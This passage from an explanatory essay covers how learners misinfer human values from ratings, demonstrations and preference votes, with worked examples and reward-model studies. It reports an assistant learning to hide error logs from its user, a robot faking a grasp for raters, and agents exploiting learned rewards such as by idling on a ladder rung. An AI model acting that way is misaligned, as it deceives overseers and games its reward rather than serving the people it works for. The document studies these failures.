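where $\ker E$ contains every list of weights that $E$ sends to zero. If the learner already knows something about the weights, it only needs to consider the members of $\ker E$ that are compatible with that knowledge. Nothing in this formula depends on noise, because the ratings are exact. Rating the same observations again only adds copies of rows that $E$ already has, which leaves $\ker E$ as it was.

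Lang and Forré also prove when the ambiguity vanishes, a property they call completeness. It is enough that the actual features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted combination of the judge's beliefs:

$$\lambda(\xi)=\sum_o Z_{\xi o}\,\epsilon(o).$$

The same combination of the judge's ratings then gives the true value of the behaviour. This condition is also necessary if the learner knows nothing about the weights in advance. It requires the judge's beliefs to vary enough to cover every feature that can occur, but she doesn't have to be right about everything she sees.

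Their first example is a child called Alice, who rates four stories. The features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons, in that order, and Alice perceives them correctly. Her ratings are −3, 1, 0 and 4. If $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are her weights on the four features, each story gives one equation, in which the number in front of a weight is the strength of that feature in the story:

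$$a+d=-3,\qquad b+d=1,\qquad c+d=0,\qquad 3b+2d=4.$$

The second and fourth equations contain only $b$ and $d$, so $b=2$ and $d=-1$. The first equation then gives a weight of −2 for rule-breaking, and the third gives 1 for scariness. Alice likes stories that jump about in time and are a little scary, and dislikes lessons and rule-breaking. These four ratings are enough to work out her opinion of any other story.

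Only the third story is scary, so if Alice never hears it, the weight on scariness could be anything. Rating the other three a hundred times each would not change that. Lang and Forré show that outside knowledge can resolve the ambiguity. For example, if we know that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, the weight has to be 1.

In the second example, a reviewer rates four blocks of code, and the features are vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. One block contains a vulnerability that she doesn't notice. Its actual features are $(1,0,0,1)$, but she believes they are $(0,0,0,1)$. She notices no vulnerability in the other blocks either, so the first column of $E$ contains only zeros. If $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are her weights on the four features, her ratings are $b+d$, $c+d$, $3b+2d$ and $d$. None of them includes $a$, the weight on vulnerability,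 so her ratings are the same whether she hates vulnerabilities, loves them or doesn't care. A learner could therefore infer a reward that favors vulnerabilities, even though the code was in full view and no rating was noisy. Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability she does notice puts a 1 in the first column and removes the ambiguity. She still misjudges the other vulnerable block, but this does no harm if the learner knows that she does.

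That condition is hard to meet because nobody has a list of the features a real reviewer uses, let alone her beliefs about them. Lang and Forré prove that a different model can replace the exact one if it can express her concepts and beliefs and leaves no ambiguity of its own.

### When the learner is wrong about what the judge saw

The numbers from here to the end of the code example are an extension and don't come from Lang and Forré's paper. Suppose the reviewer's true weights are −4 for vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity, and she rates all five blocks.

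| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 1 (she sees 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a learner has features that detect every vulnerability and assumes that the reviewer saw them all too. It fits the weights by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. Blocks B, C and D give the correct weights for syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Blocks A and E look identical to the learner, but one was rated −1 and the other 3, so it predicts the average, 1, for both. Validity contributes 3 to that prediction, so the learner estimates the weight on vulnerability as −2, half the true figure.

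The errors in its predictions are −2 for block A and +2 for block E. The reviewer applied the same values to both blocks but didn't see the vulnerability in one of them. The errors average zero and look as if they came from an inconsistent reviewer, or from two reviewers who disagree.

Now suppose she misses nine vulnerabilities for each one she notices. The average rating of a vulnerable block is $(-1+9\times 3)/10=2.6$, so the learner estimates the weight as $2.6-3=-0.4$. In general, if she notices a share $q$ of the vulnerabilities, the estimate is $-4q$ and the typical size of the errors on vulnerable blocks is $4\sqrt{q(1-q)}$.

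| Share of vulnerabilities she notices | Estimated weight | Typical error in predicted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All | −4 | 0 |
| Half | −2 | 2 |
| One in ten | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

More labels in the same ratio don't change these estimates, but they make the learner more confident in them. With 10,000 ratings of vulnerable blocks, the usual standard error on the −0.4 estimate would be about 0.012. The estimate is also far enough off to change decisions. Making code simpler is worth 1 point, so a model trained on this reward would accept a vulnerability in exchange for simpler code, a trade the reviewer would rate at −3.

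Cleaning the labels makes the problem worse. One rating of −1 among nine ratings of 3 for apparently identical code looks like a mistake. A majority vote would overrule it, and an outlier filter would delete it. But it's the only one of the ten that reflects what the reviewer thinks of vulnerable code. Removing it moves the estimate from −0.4 to 0 and leaves nine ratings that agree perfectly. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the reviewer and the learner were judging by the same features.

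### Not seeing, not understanding and judging badly

A judge can miss a feature even when there is no difference in concepts. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The people knew what grasping was, but they couldn't judge depth from the video. More ratings of the same video would have rewarded the trick more reliably. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate.

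Under partial observation, the judge has the concept but lacks the information to apply it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that if the judge sees only part of what happens, standard RLHF rewards what looks good to her, even with unlimited comparisons. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the user sees. If the user takes a log without errors as a good sign, the assistant learns to hide the errors.

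Modelling the user's beliefs helps, but not always. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the user can't rate the two cases differently. Standard RLHF found the best behaviour in none of four simulated cases, while a learner that modelled the user's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain.

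Lang and Forré distinguish a judge who can't see all of the behaviour from one who sees it all but can't work out its features. Their example of the second is a mathematical proof, which a person may read in full without being able to tell whether it's correct. One way to tell the two apart is to give the judge the missing information in terms she already understands. Someone who is shown the robot's hand from the side will change her rating at once, as the AI judge did when it was given the passages about house extensions. But a clearer view of the proof won't help someone who can't follow it.

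The distinction isn't sharp, though. One reviewer may understand buffer overflows, a common kind of vulnerability, but overlook one at the end of a long day. Another may never have heard of them. Only the second reviewer lacks the concept, but both have the same zero in the matrix $E$ and give the same rating. A tool that highlights the suspicious line of code would be enough for the first, while the second needs to learn what is wrong with it.

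A biased judge has the concept and perceives the feature, but gives it more or less weight than she would on reflection. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' state can push their preferences in a consistent direction on certain kinds of prompt, and that people who work under the same conditions may share the bias. It gives the example of a shift from 50% to 53% in how often people choose one answer. In the Bradley-Terry formula this is a score difference of only $\ln(0.53/0.47)\approx 0.12$, but if the shift always favours the same kind of wording, a reward model can learn to reward that wording. Unlike a missing concept, this kind of bias may go away if the same people rate under different conditions.

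However, it can be impossible to tell a bias from a failure to perceive using ratings alone, because the ratings depend only on the product $ER$. A reviewer who registers every vulnerability at half its strength and gives it a weight of −4 produces the same ratings as one who registers it fully and gives it −2. The second reviewer's −2 may be what she really thinks, or it may be a bias towards leniency. A good fit to her ratings also doesn't show that a model describes her correctly. Lang and Forré point out that a trivial model with a single feature, "goodness", can represent any values and any feedback.

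In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove more generally that a person's behaviour can be split in more than one way into what she wants and how she plans to get it, and that preferring simpler explanations doesn't reliably select the right split. They conclude that a learner needs some assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from observing behaviour alone. Asking the code reviewer to mark every vulnerability she can find could solve part of the problem, because it would provide evidence about $E$ separately from $R$, which another 10,000 ratings would not.

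## What goes wrong when a learner infers values from what people do?

A person's choice of action depends on what she sees, as a reviewer's rating of a block of code does, and also on what she thinks each action will lead to. Inverse reinforcement learning infers her values only from her actions, and standard versions assume she knows how the task works. If she doesn't, the algorithm has to treat her mistakes as preferences or random slips.

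### Alice and the closed courtyard

Rane and colleagues illustrate this with another Alice, an adult looking for coffee. She loves a small bakery and would settle for a fast-food place where she has to queue and overpay. The bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. Some are unlocked, so she could cut through, but she doesn't know that. She walks to the fast-food place, and an observer who assumes she knows about the unlocked buildings concludes she prefers it to the bakery.

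Alice is planning with a construal, a simplified picture of the task. The idea comes from the cognitive scientist Mark Ho and colleagues, who argue that people leave details out of their plans to save effort. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) give the example of a driver overtaking another car. She has to think about the car ahead and the car in the passing lane, but can ignore a car parked at the roadside because it wouldn't change her plan. In their model, the value of a construal is how well she would do by acting on it in the real world, minus one point for each object she has to keep in mind.

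Alice construes every building as a wall. She may never have tried the doors, or it may never have occurred to her that people can walk through an office building. Only the second explanation involves a missing concept, but the mathematics is the same in both cases.

A standard learner uses the true dynamics $T$, the actual probabilities with which each action leads to each next situation. If $\zeta$ is the route Alice took, the learner's belief about her reward function $R$ is

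$$P(R\mid\zeta)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_t \pi_{R,T}(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_{R,T}(a\mid s)$ is the probability that someone with reward $R$ who knows $T$ would take action $a$ in situation $s$. Rane and colleagues replace this with a joint belief about her reward and her construed dynamics $\tilde T$:

$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\;\propto\;P(R,\tilde T)\prod_t \pi_{R,\tilde T}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A learner watches Alice on three trips in different neighbourhoods. On trips 1 and 3, the bakery is in a closed courtyard and she gets fast food instead. On trip 2, the bakery is on an open street and she goes there. Suppose she chooses what fits her preferences and beliefs 95% of the time, and the learner starts with even odds on everything it doesn't know.

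| She prefers | She knows about the doors | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.857 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.045 |

The standard learner compares only the rows in which she knows about the doors, so it assigns a 95% probability to her preferring fast food and treats trip 2 as a random slip. The joint learner compares all four rows and assigns a probability of about 90% to her preferring the bakery.

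The joint learner needs trip 2 to infer that she prefers the bakery. If it only sees closed courtyards, three of the four rows explain her behaviour equally well, and the probability it assigns to that preference never rises above about a third, however many trips it observes. It still does better than the standard learner, but only because it remains uncertain.

Behaviour leaves much about a person's rewards and beliefs open. With 10 situations and 4 actions, a complete record of how someone behaves supplies 30 numbers, but by Rawat and Rust's formula, the rewards, beliefs and discounting behind that behaviour contain 431. Economists often narrow the possibilities by assuming that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and it is false of Alice. Sometimes it's safer to assume the reward. For example, researchers could infer what professional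 tennis players believed about their own serves by assuming that the players wanted to win the game. Observing people in environments that work differently also helps, as it did on trip 2.

### How large can the error be?

Rane and colleagues borrow a bound from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. It compares two policies on the real task, one learned with the person's construal and one learned without it:

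$$\big|v^{\text{with}}-v^{\text{without}}\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\big\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\rVert_1 .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later, and $|R|^{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. The last factor, which ranges from 0 to 2, measures how far the person's picture departs from the truth at its worst point. The bound grows quickly with longer-term planning. With $\gamma=0.9$ the fraction is 90 times the largest reward, and with $\gamma=0.99$ it is 9,900 times.

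Viano and colleagues prove that the bound is tight, so it can't be improved in general, but it is of little use in Alice's case. Any policy earns between $-|R|^{\max}$ and $|R|^{\max}$ per step, so two policies can never differ by more than $2|R|^{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Alice thinks it is impossible to walk through a door that will certainly let her through, which makes the last factor in the bound 2. The bound is then larger than the maximum possible difference for any $\gamma$ greater than one half. It is useful when people are slightly wrong about the odds, but not when they are as wrong as Alice is.

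### The maze experiment

To test whether the error occurs in practice, Rane and colleagues turned the story into mazes. Each maze has a pink goal, a yellow goal and several blue blocks. Some blocks contain pale squares, called notches, that a walker can pass through. They simulated four walkers, one for each combination of preferred goal and understanding of notches, and sent each through three mazes.

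In the hard scenario, the walker prefers pink but thinks every block is a solid obstacle, and reaches the pink goal in only one of the three mazes. The standard learner confidently inferred that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint learner inferred the preference correctly. When the walkers understood notches, the joint learner did as well as the standard one.

The researchers then showed replays of the same routes to 100 people and asked them whether each walker had realised that notches were passable and whether they preferred pink. In the hard scenario, 70% got the preference right, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three.

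Across the four scenarios, people's inferences about the reward correlated at 0.970 with the joint learner's and at 0.757 with the standard learner's. Each correlation rests on only four points, which is too few to compare them. The usual 95% interval around 0.757 runs from about −0.75 to 0.99, which includes 0.970. The hard scenario is better evidence, because most people there rejected the answer that the standard learner was confident in.

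Both the people and the joint learner had help, though. The instructions told participants that walkers always choose their preferred goal if they think they can reach it, and that some walkers may not be paying attention to notches. The researchers also built the possible construals into the joint learner. They acknowledge that a hard-coded list would be inadequate in the real world, where a person might overlook any of countless features. A learner also needs a concept before it can consider that somebody else lacks it. If it doesn't distinguish locked buildings from unlocked ones, it can't work out that Alice has missed an open door.

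### Drivers who ignore ice

A wrong reward can fit Alice's behaviour fairly well, but some construals produce behaviour that no plausible reward explains. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who tends to ignore ice, on a small grid with traffic cones and parked cars. They gave a standard learner the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice between cones. It could also adjust how randomly the driver acted and how much she discounted the future. The driver crossed two icy patches about equally often because she ignored the ice. The best-fitting standard learner crossed one patch, largely avoided the other and sometimes didn't reach the goal.

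They also built a learner that infers what a driver pays attention to. In ten traffic scenes from Waymo's public driving data, it recovered the attentional habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. But it was given the drivers' rewards and the list of possible habits, and the researchers haven't yet tested it on human drivers. On the small grid, it had more trouble detecting a tendency to overlook parked cars than a tendency to overlook cones. The tendency to overlook parked cars rarely showed because hitting one carries such a large penalty that the simulated drivers usually paid attention to them whatever their habits were.

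### Robots with different features

A robot can also misread someone who understands the task perfectly. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed more than 100 papers on how robots represent their tasks. A person who hands a robot a cup of coffee may care about its angle and about keeping it away from her laptop. She acts on her own features, $\phi_H(o_H)$, which she extracts from what she observes. The robot interprets her actions as if she had used its features, $\phi_R(o_R)$. They propose to measure the alignment between the two by

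$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H)=-\min_F\sum_{\mathbf s}\big\lVert F^{\top}\phi_R(o_R)-\phi_H(o_H)\big\rVert^2-\lambda\,\dim(\Phi_R).$$

The matrix $F$ takes weighted sums of the robot's features to match the person's features as closely as possible in every situation $\mathbf s$. The last term subtracts a penalty for each feature the robot uses, because irrelevant features can lead the robot to learn accidental patterns.

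For the rubbish robot with no concept of money, no choice of $F$ can recover the owner's distinction between a banknote and a receipt, so the measure correctly shows a mismatch. The robot with separate concepts for dry and wet rubbish scores much better. Adding the two gives the owner's concept exactly, so the robot receives only a small penalty for the extra feature, even though it left the apple core on the carpet. A good score therefore means that the robot could learn the owner's values from suitable lessons, but not that her actual lessons will be suitable.

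Few researchers have measured alignment in this way. In one comparison that Bobu and colleagues reproduce, a robot that learned its features one at a time from a person had a third the alignment error of a robot that worked from raw observations. When the learned features were noisy, the advantage disappeared. Better alignment also took more human effort, either to teach the features or to design training to produce them.

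### Rewards from someone who misunderstands the task

Sometimes people write the reward themselves, and their beliefs about the task affect what they write. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an agent that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has mixed up which is which. Any reward that would produce the right result if her beliefs were correct sends the real agent to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan use the example to prove that there may be no single reward that works both under the person's beliefs and in reality. They conclude that it no longer makes sense to look for the person's "true" reward.

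The example doesn't fully support the conclusion, because the supervisor can only reward pressing a switch. The agent collects reward for taking an action in a situation, and it can't act again once it reaches either end state. If the supervisor could reward arrival in the safe state, the same reward would work whichever switch led there.

Their remedy is still useful. They treat the written reward as a clue to what the person expects to happen. Their algorithm finds the states that the best plans would always visit if the world worked as she believes, since these may be her goals, and the states those plans would never visit, since she may want the agent to avoid them. It then looks for a plan that meets all these possible expectations in the real world. If there isn't one, it asks her about the states that prevent it, for example "do I need to avoid this one?"

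On grids of 9 to 144 squares, the algorithm needed 1 to 14 questions on average. A simplified version of inverse reward design, a method that infers one true reward from the written one, violated about one to six expectations per problem. The new algorithm had an advantage because the researchers gave it the person's beliefs about the grid and had a simulated user answer every question correctly.

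### Does a nearly correct model of the person give a nearly correct reward?

No model of how people choose will ever be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the reward a learner infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a result that holds for any task with continuous actions, such as steering, any set of demonstrations and any model of the person. However small an error we allow in the model, there is a possible person whom the model fits to within that error but whose true reward is very different from the inferred one.

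To construct such a person, they change her behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. She might be unusually likely to steer by 12.37 degrees, but no likelier than the model predicts to steer by 12.36 or 12.38. Real people don't behave like that, and Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice. Under a condition that rules it out, they prove that

$$E\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;E_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

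The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred reward weights $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly the model $\tilde\pi$ predicts the person's actual choices $\pi^*$, averaged over the situations she visits. If her beliefs about the dynamics are wrong, this divergence can grow with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, as in the bound that Rane and colleagues use. Because the distance is squared, the divergence has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound on the distance itself.

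The constant $c$ comes from the condition, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that making chocolate more rewarding never makes a chocolate lover switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates the condition. Taken literally, the condition also requires every action to carry some information about the reward, but a step along a street that leads to both the bakery and the fast-food place carries none.

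Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than the theory. In simulated mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the learner's model of human behaviour went with small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and had the learner infer where the landing pad was. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then shifted the learner's model in steps from a near-perfect pilot towards that policy. The error in the inferred location shrank as the model improved.

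Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they work out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the error in the inferred reward passes a given threshold, and find that very mild departures can lead to very large errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), their longer paper, cites experimental evidence on both sides. Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that errors in the inferred reward shrink as the model of the person improves, but Rachel Freedman and colleagues found that being wrong about which options a person was choosing between can be catastrophic.

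Alice's case is the kind that Freedman and colleagues studied, and it shows why Hong and colleagues' encouraging result may not help when concepts are mismatched. If a model predicts that Alice will do something 90% of the time and she does it 95% of the time, the divergence is about 0.017. In the invented example, the standard learner's model of a bakery lover is exactly right on the open street, but at the closed courtyard it predicts 5% where the true figure is 95%, a divergence of about 2.65. A missing concept tends to produce errors like this, which are large but confined to the situations where the concept matters. Improving the model everywhere else would not correct the learner's mistake about what Alice likes.

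### Means taken for ends

A learner can also misread someone whose concepts it shares and whose beliefs are correct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

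Common methods of reward learning make this mistake systematically. They show people pairs of short clips and assume that people choose the clip in which more reward occurs. But people also consider where a clip ends. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the probability of choosing clip $h$ over clip $h'$ is

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s_t)+V(s_T)-\sum_t r(s'_t)-V(s'_{T'})\Big),$$

where $V$ is how much reward the person expects from the final state onwards. If the clips are one step long and start in the same state, the rewards at the start cancel and only $V$ influences the choice. They prove that the learned reward is then equal to $V$ plus a constant. With longer clips, it is a mixture of reward and usefulness.

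Even a little of this mixture can be disastrous. Suppose an agent gets 20 points for reaching a goal, loses 1 point on the step before it, and has to wait 100 steps on average before it can try again. If it keeps pursuing the goal, it earns 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward gives the preparatory step 1 point because that step is useful. Under the learned reward, the agent earns 1 point per step by staying at the preparatory step forever, compared with about 0.21 by continuing to pursue the goal. If it stays, it loses 1 point per step under the true reward, which is the worst possible result. Any learned reward above about 0.2 points for the preparatory step would have the same effect.

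This happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross a ladder to get a key, and completing the level ends the game. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward learned from people, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

Rewarding an agent for reaching useful states is harmless if the agent is also penalised for leaving them. In the version Rawat and Rust describe, the reward at each step includes the discounted usefulness of the next state minus the usefulness of the current state. This leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but only while the environment's dynamics stay the same.

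Mistaken beliefs can make the confusion between means and ends worse, because a person judges usefulness by her own picture of the situation. If Alice doesn't know that a building is unlocked, she would rate a spot beside it as a dead end, and a reward learned from her ratings could steer a delivery robot away from a good shortcut. Telling her about the door would change her rating, but more information about vegetables wouldn't change the dinner order of someone who already knows they are healthy. To find out whether that person likes vegetables, the assistant could ask what she would order if the ice cream were just as healthy.

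## What goes wrong in reward models and fine-tuning?

A vote between two answers, like Alice's walk to the fast-food place, shows what someone chose but not why. When developers train a language model on a reward learned from such votes, a wrong guess about why people chose an answer can change how the model writes.

### From one vote to a changed model

Suppose a reward model scores answers on three features (being correct, being long and being hedged) and all three weights start at zero. The winning answer, like the one that named Cyril Ramaphosa, has all three features and the loser has none. One step of training on this vote changes the weights by

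$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,(1-P)\,\big(f(a)-f(b)\big),$$

where $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ list the features of the winner and the loser, $P$ is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, and $\eta$ is the step size. At the start $P$ is 0.5, so with a step size of 1 each weight rises by 0.5. The model now gives this vote a probability of 82%. But it also prefers a long, hedged, wrong answer to a short, plain, correct one, with a probability of 62%.

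More votes of the same kind raise all three weights together and strengthen that preference. A different kind of vote helps immediately. If the person picks a short, plain, correct answer over a long, hedged, wrong one, the next step moves the weight on correctness to 1.12 and the weights on length and hedging to −0.12.

The second vote can't help if the reward model has no feature for correctness. The first vote then raises the weights on length and hedging to 0.5, and the second lowers both to −0.23. The person looks inconsistent, although she wanted the correct answer both times.

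Real reward models learn from far more votes, but many of their features occur together too. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, stress that preference data leave the reward underdetermined whatever the sample size. The next stage of training then acts on every weight, including the accidental ones. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from it, the ideal result of RLHF is

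$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With the weights from the first vote and a $\beta$ of 0.5, hedging makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to the same answer without it, whether or not the person cared about hedging.

### Selection makes a rare disagreement common

Suppose people want answers backed by real sources, but the reward model has a feature that responds to anything that looks like a citation. Of a language model's answers, 80% cite nothing, 19% cite real sources and 1% cite invented ones. People value these at 0, 2 and −2. The reward model scores them 0, 2 and 4, because the answers with invented sources contain twice as many citations as those with real ones. The developer then generates several answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score.

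| Answers generated per question | Share of kept answers with invented sources | Average score | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.24 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 63% | 3.27 | −0.54 |

A little selection helps, because it mostly replaces answers that cite nothing with answers that cite real sources. Heavier selection picks out the rare answers with invented sources, where the feature and the concept differ. The score keeps rising throughout, so it doesn't reveal the problem. RLHF has the same effect more gradually. By the formula above, answers with invented sources make up 20% of the output when $\beta$ is 1 and 73% when it is 0.5.

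A test on ordinary answers would not reveal the problem. If the developer draws pairs of answers at random from the original model and ignores ties, the reward model ranks 94% of the pairs as people would. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. When developers try to remove a bias from a reward model, they may succeed, shift the bias to another feature or overcorrect. No score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the testers know the true reward.

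They also show the second outcome in practice. They trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted points for length. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy didn't change from before training, so the penalty caused the shift. The underlying problem was probably limited data rather than mismatched concepts, because people have a good concept of overconfidence, but the votes had not trained the reward model to tell a confident answer from a correct one.

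Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on removing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias was gone. They recommend testing the answers a model gives after training, and tracking several features at once, such as length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This approach works for features that somebody has thought of, but it would miss a feature that the reward model uses and people have no name for.

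### What do people's votes contain?

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven public datasets to find out which features predict people's votes, without deciding in advance what to look for. They subtracted the embedding of one answer in each pair from the embedding of the other and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder had 32 features per dataset, about four of which were active for a typical pair. For each feature, they gave GPT-5 five pairs where it was strongly active and had the model describe how the answers differed. A second model then applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped features whose descriptions didn't fit. They used logistic regression to estimate how each remaining feature changed an answer's chance of winning, controlling for the difference in length.

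The method separates what a dataset can measure from what its voters preferred. If both answers in every pair express secular values, or both express traditional ones, the votes can't show which the voters prefer. This is Lang and Forré's ambiguity in practice, and a developer can check for it before paying anyone to vote. In two of the datasets, people received the same instructions, but the datasets measured different things. One contained answers from 21 models, and those answers differed mostly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. The other contained answers from a single model that was asked to express diverse values, and those differed more in content.

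On LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, headings and bullet points raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. Some preferences changed direction between datasets. Jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. Developers often mix such datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture receives contradictory votes that look like noise, even though each group of voters may have been consistent about what it wanted.

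In the Community Alignment dataset, voters were 34 points less likely to choose answers that emphasised sustainability. Movva and colleagues doubt that the voters disliked environmentalism, because three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In the examples the researchers read, sustainability had nothing to do with the question, so the voters were probably rejecting irrelevance rather than the topic itself. A reward model that learned to penalise the topic would mark down environmental advice even for someone who had asked for it.

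The best explanation for this case is too little data, since votes on questions about the environment would separate the two features. But the analysis also lacks a concept, because it can hardly represent relevance when its features come only from the answers. A reward model also takes the question as input, so it may represent relevance better.

The researchers then used the features to clean data. Three of the five strongest preferences on LMArena were potentially unsafe. In many pairs, voters chose an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that refused. A reward model trained on these votes picked the safe answer only 8.9% of the time on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. After the researchers reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, its score rose to 46.2%, and its other abilities didn't measurably change.

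Random error pulls a score towards the level of guessing, so it can't be the main cause of a score this far below that level. There is also no sign of a concept mismatch. The reward model seems to have learned what these voters wanted, but the developers wanted something else. Reversing the votes settled this difference in values in the developers' favour. A human-readable concept was still useful for identifying which 1,000 votes to change.

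Movva and colleagues caution that a feature may predict votes without being the reason for them. A reward model can learn the feature either way. When voters had written down their reasons, 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The features also captured only about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. The rest could reflect ordinary properties that 32 features are too few to cover, or groupings that don't fit a short description.

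In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues propose a way to examine a model after training. They reward small models for using positive words, based on a published list of word ratings, so the correct feedback for each word is known. A probe then uses the model's activations to estimate how positive a rating the model has learned for each word. If the list rates "precious" as positive and the probe's estimate is negative, the model has learned something other than what the feedback taught. The method assumes that stronger feedback moves the activations further from those of a neutral word, which may not hold for every concept.

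### Features that merely accompany the right answer

Researchers have studied this problem for years as causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in training but doesn't make it right. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) reports that earlier work found it in systems that imitate people and in ordinary reinforcement learning, and calls it "reward confusion" when it arises in a model learning a reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* found that hiding part of the situation from the learner makes causal confusion worse. Its experiments also showed the pattern in the table above. Training on a mistaken reward led the agent into situations unlike those people had judged, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

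Experimenters can test for the problem by planting a false clue. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), users suggested an answer, and the researchers arranged the training data so that replies beginning "Yes, you are right" tended to be correct. When they changed how often replies with that phrase were correct, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell to 0.47 in the worst case, about the same as a random reward model. With a second kind of planted clue, it fell to 0.31, far enough below one half to show that the clue was leading the model to prefer wrong answers. A reward model trained on the same data without the clue did better, so the problem came from the data. The paper's own method, which tries to separate the clue from the rest of the representation, stayed within 0.05 of that better model's accuracy on the first test.

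Reward models show similar faults without anyone planting them, though the faults are shrinking. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all five reward models it tested favoured answers that agreed with the user, but the four newer ones did so much less than the oldest. The direction of a bias depends on the data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that several reward models gave lower scores to longer solutions of mathematical problems, whereas the usual complaint is that reward models favour long answers. Better data or training seems able to correct most of these biases, which suggests that the models can usually make the distinctions they need but have learned to reward the wrong ones.

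### Reward can change what a concept means

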